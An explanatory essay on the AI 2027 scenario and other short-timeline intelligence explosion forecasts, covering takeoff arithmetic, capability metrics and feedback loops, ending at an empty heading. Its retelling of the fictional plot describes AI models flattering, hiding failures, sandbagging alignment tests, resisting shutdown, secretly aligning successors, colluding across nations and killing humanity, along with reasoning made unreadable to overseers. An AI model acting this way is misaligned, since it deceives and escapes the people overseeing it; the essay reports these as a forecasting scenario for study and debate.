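# AI 2027 and other short-timeline intelligence explosion scenarios: how they work, how likely they are, and whether to plan for them now

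## What does it mean to say that an intelligence explosion could come within a few years?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next, so that progress becomes far faster than before. The idea is about sixty years old, but the claim that such a period could start within a few years is newer. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is the best-known detailed statement of that claim. In its scenario, AI agents take over the research of a fictional American company and, over one year, go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster, and their group, the AI Futures Project, has kept revising the forecast.

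### Good's argument

Alan Turing outlined the idea in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes him as expecting thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1959 and again in the paper that is usually cited, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

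Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often omit. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century (*All quotes from Irving John Good's*, organism.earth). He was wrong about the date, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

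Good's three steps imply that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. The next machine could be twice as good and arrive in a week, or one per cent better and arrive in a decade. Good also started from a machine that beats everyone at everything. Present-day forecasters start from a lower bar, AI that is good enough at AI research, which is a large part of why an early date looks possible to them.

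### Four claims in one

The short-timeline view is really a package:

1. AI will take over most AI research within a few years.
2. AI progress will then run much faster than it does under human researchers.
3. The speed-up will last long enough to carry AI far past human ability before it meets a limit.
4. Systems that capable will transform the world outside the computer soon afterwards.

One can accept the first and reject everything after it. The philosopher David Thorstad comes close to doing so in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that people expect to follow.

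Thorstad objects that this growth has to be extraordinary. Steady exponential growth is too slow, since a thousandfold gain would take twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Theorists of the explosion therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. On one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Curves of this shape have misled people before, and Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model in which world population became infinite in 2026.

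Thorstad responds to such curves by arguing that good ideas tend to become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easiest fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies put vastly more labour and capital into the work. AI researchers would face the same difficulty. This seems to be a strong objection to a claim of improvement by many orders of magnitude, but a weaker one to a claim of, say, ten years' progress in one. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge.

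Even a very large acceleration can end early. *AI 2027* uses a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than without it, and works through a multiplier of 100. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year under human researchers. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have reached hard limits after five to ten years, AI researchers would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days, with the cost down by a factor of between 32 and about 1,000. Whether that counts as an explosion depends almost entirely on where the limits lie.

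The claim about the wider world could also be wrong even if the rest of the forecast is right. A system might do a century's worth of mathematics in a month and still have to wait for a factory to be built or a drug trial to finish.

Because the claims build on one another, their probabilities multiply. For example, someone might give 60% to automated AI research within five years, 70% to a large acceleration if that happens, 50% to the acceleration going far if it starts, and 50% to rapid change in the world if all the rest comes true. With these hypothetical figures, the chance that all four claims are true is only about 10%, even though none of the individual estimates sounds sceptical.

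### When it starts, and how long it takes

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Forecasters also estimate the length of takeoff, the period between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability, or superintelligence. A short timeline does not imply a short takeoff. One forecaster might expect automated AI research in 2028 and superintelligence fifteen years later, while another might expect automated AI research only in 2045 but superintelligence within three months of it.

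Lifland's own views in January 2026, set out in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, are a milder case. His group had built a model that forecasts two milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The second is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland expected the first about a year and a half later than the model forecast and the second about a year and a half earlier. He therefore expected the takeoff, the time between the two milestones, to be about three years shorter.

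Newspapers mostly report timelines, meaning the time left before an intelligence explosion starts. The AI Futures Project considers takeoff speed at least as important, and for anyone thinking about preparation that must be right, because it determines how much time is left to react once the explosion has started. AI 2027 is open about its uncertainty on takeoff. It gives one year as roughly the median guess for going from AI at the level of a research engineer to superhuman AI, and describes a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible, which means anything from about ten weeks to five years.

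Forecasts of dates are also easy to misread. Each one is a spread of probabilities over possible dates, and the spread is lopsided because the event cannot happen in the past but can always happen later than expected.

| Period | Chance of arrival in that period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 18% | 22% |
| 2028 | 14% | 36% |
| 2029 | 10% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 74% |
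| 2036–2045 | 10% (1% a year) | 84% |
| Later or never | 16% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%, here the middle of 2030. A forecaster with these beliefs can consistently call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 78% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of it.

When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was its authors' modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), while Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. After the group issued new forecasts, several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with the new medians. Kokotajlo's January 2026 median was the end of 2030, which is more than three years later than the old mode but about two and a half years later than his old median.

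The AI Futures Project bears some of the blame, and concedes that it did not report its old medians very prominently. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his coauthors tried to write down what they thought most likely on the big questions, though one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. They then filled in many details they knew were individually unlikely, to make it a story.

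### What the forecasters measure

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method gets the same result with a tenth of the arithmetic, the same chips supply ten times the effective compute. AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms. For example, chips and algorithms might each triple effective compute over some period, for a total factor of nine. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, algorithms would have to triple it twice in the same period. An explosion driven by better algorithms alone would therefore need algorithmic research to run twice as fast just to keep up the old pace.

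A second measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, however long the model needs. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, METR first reported 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

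Forecasters care more about how quickly time horizons double than about how long they are. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 revision, reports that growth is much faster in the newer estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that its modellers used time horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require.

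Any single test loses its use once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by combining many tests into one score. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, draws on 41 benchmarks and borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and fits all of them at once so that

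expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, easy old benchmarks and hard new ones can be placed on a single scale. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150.

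*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says it can be used to detect sudden accelerations like those that automated AI research might cause. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR used it in a report of 5 November 2026 to estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

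A steeper line doesn't show why progress sped up, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of model, which is different from AI doing the research. The steepness also depends partly on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI points to IQ points, in that modelling choices set the size of the intervals, so ten points in one part of the scale need not mean the same gain as ten points in another. It also raises the possibility that the speed-up since 2024, visible in both ECI and time horizons, is an artefact the two measures share.

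### Three loops and three kinds of explosion

Effective compute can grow through better algorithms, better chips or more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought, is based on this division. AI could contribute to each kind of growth, and the resulting feedback loops differ most in how long one cycle takes.

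In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI. Some improvements go into use within days; others have to wait for a training run of weeks or months. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, but fabrication plants have to produce them before anyone benefits, which adds at least months. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more plants, chipmaking machines and power supply, which currently takes years.

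The software loop alone would produce a software explosion, using roughly the chips that already exist. Adding better chip designs would produce what the Forethought researchers call an AI-technology explosion. All three loops together would produce what they call a full-stack explosion, which would involve much of heavy industry. The type of explosion affects who would notice it and who would take part. A software explosion could happen inside one company's data centres, while a full-stack explosion would need mines, factories and building sites, probably in many countries.

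The explosion in AI 2027 is mainly a software explosion. Lifland expected a shorter takeoff than in his group's model because the model left out the feedback loops from automating hardware research and the wider economy.

### The main texts

Kokotajlo wrote a first scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. AI 2027 says he got many things wrong but foresaw models that reason step by step, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

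Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extended the trend in effective compute and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He argued that millions of automated researchers could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

*AI 2027* followed in April 2025. Its co-author Scott Alexander summarized the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve slowly through 2026, an intelligence explosion passes the human level in mid-2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the scenario's forecasting models with the AI Futures Model. In its August 2026 update, the group reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

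The boldest recent claim comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that a naive extrapolation leaves perhaps less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successor without human help. METR's researchers had found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The researchers also thought that, by default, the pace of AI development could rise further.

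## What happens, step by step, in AI 2027?

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, presents a forecast as a story that runs from mid-2025 to 2030 and has two endings. AI systems kill everyone in one ending, and people narrowly keep control in the other.

### How the authors wrote it

Five people wrote the scenario. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision, and Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined about six months later. Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander spent far less time on it than the others but rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. In an interview published in August 2026 by AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said that his rewriting probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

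The AI 2027 team started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and collected comments from more than 100 people. They finished the disastrous ending first, then added the second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

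AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess that aims for accuracy and isn't meant as a recommendation. It calls such a forecast impossible, about as hard as predicting the course of a third world war in 2027, but considers it worth trying, partly because other people can check concrete predictions later.

AI 2027 is named for the year its authors considered most likely, though their medians were later, as they pointed out in a note on the website in November 2025. According to Lifland, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but they kept the date because moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work and the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

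Lifland also described a problem with any "most likely" story. If there is a 3% chance each month of some very strange event, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the next month will never include one, yet the chance of at least one over five years is 84%. AI 2027 therefore includes some events that its authors considered individually improbable, and Lifland thinks it should probably have included more.

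### Mid-2025 to the end of 2026

AI 2027 opens with AI agents that companies advertise as personal assistants that can order a meal or add up a spreadsheet. These agents are unreliable, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Specialized coding agents, however, already save programmers hours and sometimes days.

The leading company in AI 2027 is OpenBrain, a fictional company used to avoid singling out a real one. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. By late 2025 it has spent $100 billion on a network of data centres, and it trains a model called Agent-1 with about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4 needed. Its managers then make the scenario's first important decision, which is to concentrate on models that can speed up AI research. The more of its own research OpenBrain can automate, the faster it can pull away from its American and Chinese competitors. This strategy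 relies on the assumption that training can teach models this kind of work, which is fairly plausible for coding because a computer can quickly check whether code runs.

In early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with Agent-1's help than it would without it. Agent-1 knows more facts than any human but fails at simple tasks that take many steps. AI 2027 compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

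China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company, DeepCent (also fictional), is six months behind OpenBrain. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership decides to catch up, so it begins to nationalize AI research and builds a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Its intelligence agencies also plan to steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, the several terabytes of numbers that make up the trained system. They expect to get only one chance, so they must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

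By the end of 2026, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington. AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to this point than afterwards. The forecast for 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI does enough of the research to change those trends, and the forecast relies on guesses about how much.

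### The five agents

The rest of the plot follows a series of models, each helping to build the next. The multiplier in the table is for algorithmic progress, and a dash means the narrative gives no figure.

| Model | Date | Copies | Speed compared with a human | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | – | – | 1.5 in early 2026, 2 by January 2027 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Thousands | – | 3 |
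| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000, then 250,000 in June | 30 times | 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 times, later 60 | 50 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 | About 100 times, as an assistant | – |

In March, the copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. This speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because adding coders helps less and less when other parts of the work hold research back. *AI 2027* calls the fourfold figure an "uncertain best guess" in a footnote. Total AI progress speeds up even less, because half of it comes from more computing power, and that half keeps its usual pace. *AI 2027* therefore equates June's tenfold multiplier for algorithmic progress with a total speed-up of about five.

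If each multiplier holds until the next one appears, OpenBrain does about five years' worth of human-paced algorithmic research between January and August 2027, and more than eight years' worth in September and October alone. Most of the explosion therefore happens after Agent-4 arrives, when the people in the story also have to make their most important decision.

### January to August 2027

Agent-2 never really finishes training, because OpenBrain updates it every day on data that the previous day's version produced. It is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing what to study, only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection if it tried. OpenBrain decides not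 to release it, and the only people who know what it can do are a small group of staff and officials and the Chinese spies inside the company.

In February OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the American government. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but the President only adds security requirements, which come too late to prevent a theft. Chinese agents use an OpenBrain insider's credentials to copy Agent-2's weights from about 25 servers, taking roughly 4% from each, and finish in under two hours. The President responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage.

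The theft depends on OpenBrain having put speed ahead of security and on China being willing to risk a confrontation, but it requires no technical breakthrough. It matters later because it keeps the race close.

The step to Agent-3, in March, depends on technology. OpenBrain's researchers and thousands of copies of Agent-2 make two breakthroughs:

- **Neuralese.** Current models reason at length by writing out their thoughts as text, and each unit of text carries only about 17 bits of information. In the scenario, OpenBrain feeds the model's internal vectors straight back into it, which could carry over 1,000 times more. The model can then think for longer without writing anything down, but humans can no longer read its reasoning.
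- **Iterated distillation and amplification.** OpenBrain lets a model spend far more computation than usual on a problem, keeps the best answers and trains a new model to reach them quickly. Then it repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go in this way, but in Go it is always clear who has won. The scenario requires models that can also judge work with no clear right answer.

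As far as the authors knew, no leading company was using neuralese in its best models when they wrote. They suggest that something else could play the same role in the story, such as an artificial language that humans find hard to follow. But they also accept that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English. In that case people would notice misaligned goals much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Much of what happens in the autumn of 2027 therefore depends on a guess about how the models will be designed.

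Agent-3 automates coding, but coding is only part of research. OpenBrain uses its new workforce to build training exercises for the missing skills. In one exercise, a thousand copies are given some chips and a research problem, then rewarded for impressive results. AI 2027 assumes that research taste can be taught this way, although feedback is slow and data is scarce. By June the training has largely worked. Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful, although research would still slow by half without them.

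In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Among the public, 25% approve of the company and 60% disapprove. By August the White House understands that an intelligence explosion is under way, and it chooses to concentrate on winning rather than try to slow things down. It tightens chip export controls, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. China is two months behind, with a research multiplier of 10 compared with America's 25. It would like an arms control treaty, but its overtures are unsuccessful.

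### Agent-4 and the committee

Agent-4 arrives in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and together the copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It is also misaligned, which means its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it.

AI 2027 traces the problem to training. OpenBrain has written a document, the Spec, describing how its models should behave, but it can't look inside a model to check whether it has learned to follow the Spec. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and only a small part rewards honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest.

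The misalignment gets worse with each model. Agent-2 is mostly aligned but tends to flatter. Agent-3 covers up its failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting, but it isn't plotting anything. These incidents become less frequent during its honesty training, which could mean it has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-4 deliberately works against the company. It aims to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, and it plans to build a successor that shares its goals and ignores the Spec.

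The AI doesn't try to escape, an idea Lifland credited to Kokotajlo in the AXRP interview. The leading companies hold most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would have too few to keep up with the AIs still inside those companies, and people might notice it and unite against it. An AI that stays might take over the company's decisions first and the government's later. Lifland thought escape would make more sense for an AI that doubted it could align its successor to itself.

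OpenBrain finds warning signs. When testers add random noise to Agent-4, the model gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when it has no reason to, but such probes raise false alarms too. By now Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity. The safety team wants to shelve it and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even a less capable one. The managers reply that the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

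In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The story splits here according to how the committee's ten members vote, and the technology is the same in both branches. Agent-4 does more than eight years' worth of ordinary algorithmic research in two months, so the people who fear China don't want to pause its work for that long.

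### The race ending

In the ending that AI 2027 describes as more plausible, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, which removes the warning signs but doesn't fix the underlying problem.

Agent-4 now has to give its successor the goals it chooses, which OpenBrain could not do with Agent-4. In *AI 2027* it succeeds by working out how its own neural network functions and rewriting much of it as something closer to ordinary code. The result, Agent-5, is smarter and has the single purpose of making the world safe for Agent-4.

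This may be the most questionable technical step in the plot. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, objected that if aligning an AI is so hard for humans, it is probably hard for AIs too. Lifland agreed that the two are somewhat connected. His main answer was that Agent-4 puts in probably at least 1,000 times as much effort as human researchers would, after adjusting for quality. He also suggested that an AI might find it easier to pass on goals it already has than humans would to instil different ones, though he was unsure. The first answer seems stronger to me, but it works only if alignment is a problem that more effort can solve.

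From here the AI's rise depends mostly on people trusting it. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November, and by December senior politicians and military leaders are talking to it for hours a day. Agent-5 is extremely good at ordinary lobbying and office politics, and its advice is better than anyone else's, but AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that Agent-5 can talk anyone into anything. The scenario describes the end of 2027 as probably the last time humans have a plausible chance of keeping control.

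In 2028 the public gets access to Agent-5. America and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories and robots. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned and secretly agrees to cooperate with Agent-5. In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace both systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve all of humanity but actually serves a compromise between the two AIs. By mid-2030 its factories need the land where people live. It releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone within hours, and its drones kill the survivors.

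Two and a half years pass between superintelligence and the takeover. When Filan asked why it takes so long, Lifland replied that the AIs have little to lose by waiting, since they already have the situation under control, and that they want to be extremely sure their factories and power plants can run without human help. He added that the authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

### The slowdown ending

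In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down somewhat and switches to a safer way of building AI. As Lifland summarized this ending for AXRP, the company has only a few months' lead in which to do this, so its staff think the new systems are probably aligned but can't be certain, and they turn out to be right. America and China then make a deal much like the one in the race ending, except that the American AI is now aligned and the Chinese AI is not.

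This requires a different human decision and a good deal of technical luck. The authors tried to write a version that would still end well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. Lifland said they couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic, because governments would have to behave in ways that were too hard to believe. He also warned that the ending might not be especially good even though the AI is aligned, since it may leave a great deal of power in very few hands.

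AI 2027 includes the slowdown ending for two main reasons. It was meant to explore which decisions separate success from failure, and to avoid the false impression of certainty that a single ending might give. AI 2027 treats slowing down as the better choice for the committee, but doesn't endorse everything else that people do in that branch.

### Which parts the authors think likely

AI 2027 was meant to give the likeliest answer to the big questions, including the timing, whether the AIs would be misaligned and how involved the government would get. Misalignment was the team's median view from the start, but Lifland was less sure how well founded that forecast was, and he described himself as generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well. The team had no quantitative model for misalignment like the ones it built for dates and takeoff speed.

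Several memorable parts of the plot are each one guess among many. Agent-4 comes to value knowledge, influence and survival for their own sake, and Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The successes and failures of safety techniques at each stage are examples of what could plausibly happen, and he was not at all confident in any of these examples.

Even human extinction is less central to AI 2027 than it looks. Lifland put the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans at below 50%, and said many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would take very little of a superintelligence's resources, so it might spare them if it cared about them even slightly. He was much more confident that humans would have lost control by then, whatever the AI did with them.

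Lifland would now most readily change the assumption that a single company leads. OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the group started writing in early 2024, and they assumed it would stay ahead. The race had tightened by the time they published, but changing the number of companies would have affected the whole plot. Lifland now expects a close race and thinks the group could have foreseen it, since no single company was going to control most of the chips.

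If several companies shared the lead, the public would probably see new capabilities sooner, and it would be harder for one firm to gain control of everything. But the companies would fear each other as well as China, and a committee like OpenBrain's might not have a two-month lead that would let it be cautious.

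## How would AI research done by AI turn into an explosion?

In AI 2027, the progress multiplier rises from 4 in March 2027, when AI takes over coding, to 50 in September. Anyone who expects an explosion has to explain why the multiplier is only 4 when AI takes over coding and why it then rises so steeply. The steep rise depends on the software loop.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and an AI that can do every part of AI research. It uses some of the chips to run copies of the AI. The copies choose which ideas to test, code the experiments, run them on the other chips and interpret the results. Most ideas fail, but some lead to better algorithms. The company can then run more copies on the same chips, or train a smarter model with the same computation. Either way, the next round of research starts with more labour than the last.

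The workforce could be very large from the start, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that a company with enough chips to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies on them, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. However, the first AI that can do all the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts, at least until better algorithms reduced the computation each copy needed.

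Eth and Davidson also estimated that, with humans doing the research, AI software was doubling in efficiency every six months, a rate between two measured trends. The computation needed to train a language model of a given quality halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but that figure leaves out improvements that companies make after the main training run. The price of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months after late 2021, but part of that drop came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They guessed that with AI doing the research, the first doublings might take a month or two.

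### Why faster staff don't mean equally fast progress

Labour uplift is how many times more productive individual staff become with AI help. It is normally much larger than the progress multiplier it produces. For example, a project might take 40 hours of coding and 60 hours of waiting for experiments, discussing results and deciding what to try next. If coding becomes 100 times faster, the project still takes 60.4 hours, so the team finishes it only about 1.7 times as fast.

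AI 2027 came with a supplement on takeoff speed that starts from much the same problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assume an AI that makes coding about 100 times faster, and estimate that software progress would become five times as fast. They get more than 1.7 because they expect a team with almost unlimited coding labour to reorganize its work. They break the gain down as follows:

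- The company can give all its chips to the most important project for a while, because that project no longer leaves them idle while people write code (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- Teams can look for ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- AI can catch bugs before an experiment starts, watch it overnight and stop it once the answer is clear (1.2 to 2 times).
- Each experiment can test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).
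- Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which might slow research slightly (0.8 to 1 times).

Together these give a multiplier of 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded down to 5 and described as just a guess. They didn't measure any of the individual factors.

Faster workers also have less computing power for each hour of their own work. If everyone in a laboratory thinks 30 times faster but the chips stay the same, each of them has a thirtieth as much computation per hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would progress with a tenth of their usual computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their normal speed. They lowered this to 40% for researchers at the leading companies, whose work needs more computation. They then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power, so that a 30-fold labour uplift makes progress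 about seven times as fast. (The formula in their footnote actually gives 26%, and a multiplier of nearly eight, but a slip of this size hardly matters beside a poll of six people.)

The same formula applies to smaller uplifts. If AI makes every researcher four times as productive, software progress runs about 2.3 times as fast. Overall AI progress, half of which still comes from added computing power, runs about 1.65 times as fast. A company could therefore truthfully report that its engineers produce four times as much as before, while outsiders see a much smaller change in how fast its models improve.

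The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes smaller speed-ups than the supplement does before AI research is fully automated. This is a large part of why it predicts a later date for the full automation of coding.

### From coder to superintelligence in about a year

*Takeoff Forecast* assumes that a superhuman coder, the forerunner of the Automated Coder in the group's later model, arrives in March 2027, and forecasts what would follow if nobody used more computing power for training. A company has a superhuman coder if it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each completing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best human coder.

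Three more milestones follow. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher at everything in AI research, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher, measured on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals in every kind of mental work.

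Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed stock of chips. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work, and ran a simulation in which that speedup rises gradually between milestones.

| Milestone | Multiplier for software progress | Time to the next milestone, humans only | Time to the next milestone, with AI | Median date |
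|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 0.3 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | April 2028 |

At a constant multiplier of 25, the nineteen years of human research in the second gap would take about nine months. But the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 as the AI improves, which cuts the time to less than four months. The third gap contains five times as much human research as the second and takes about half as long. In total, roughly 118 years of human work takes about a year.

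Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the nineteen years by assuming that about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, would produce an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and that humans would need another five years to reach a superhuman one. The stock of research would then grow from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so the stock has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years. If the first step needed ten years rather than five, the same calculation would give 60 years. Their 80% range for the next gap is 2.3 to 380 years.

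The multipliers are at least as uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods of estimating the one for the superhuman AI researcher. The factor-by-factor method that had given 5.8 for the coder gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. For the second estimate, they started from the sevenfold speed-up above, added gains from having more workers who were all as good as the best, subtracted something for lack of diversity, and got 26. For the third, they used a survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies had estimated how much 30 fast AI copies of every colleague would speed up AI progress. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and, after adjustments, gave 24.

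Much then depends on a separate survey of eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They thought research would go about six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as the median one. Research taste accounted for a factor of about 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland squared 3.25 to get the tenfold increase from 25 to 250. If the true figure were 2, the multiplier would rise only to 100.

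Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on research taste deliberately. They agree that AI researchers would soon face sharply diminishing returns if they couldn't choose better experiments than people do. But they believe there is room to choose at least 1,000 times better, since they see no sign of a ceiling among the best human researchers. Someone who thinks that researchers find good experiments mostly by trying many things, and that nobody can predict well which will work, should expect a much slower takeoff.

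The forecast is also less precise than its dates suggest. The 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and that range leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, which the simulation treats as known. A few professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave somewhat longer times for the first two gaps, about half a year and one year. In December 2025, the supplement gained a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement. It is best read as a careful statement of its two authors' beliefs, with the arithmetic laid out so others can change the numbers.

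### The condition for an explosion

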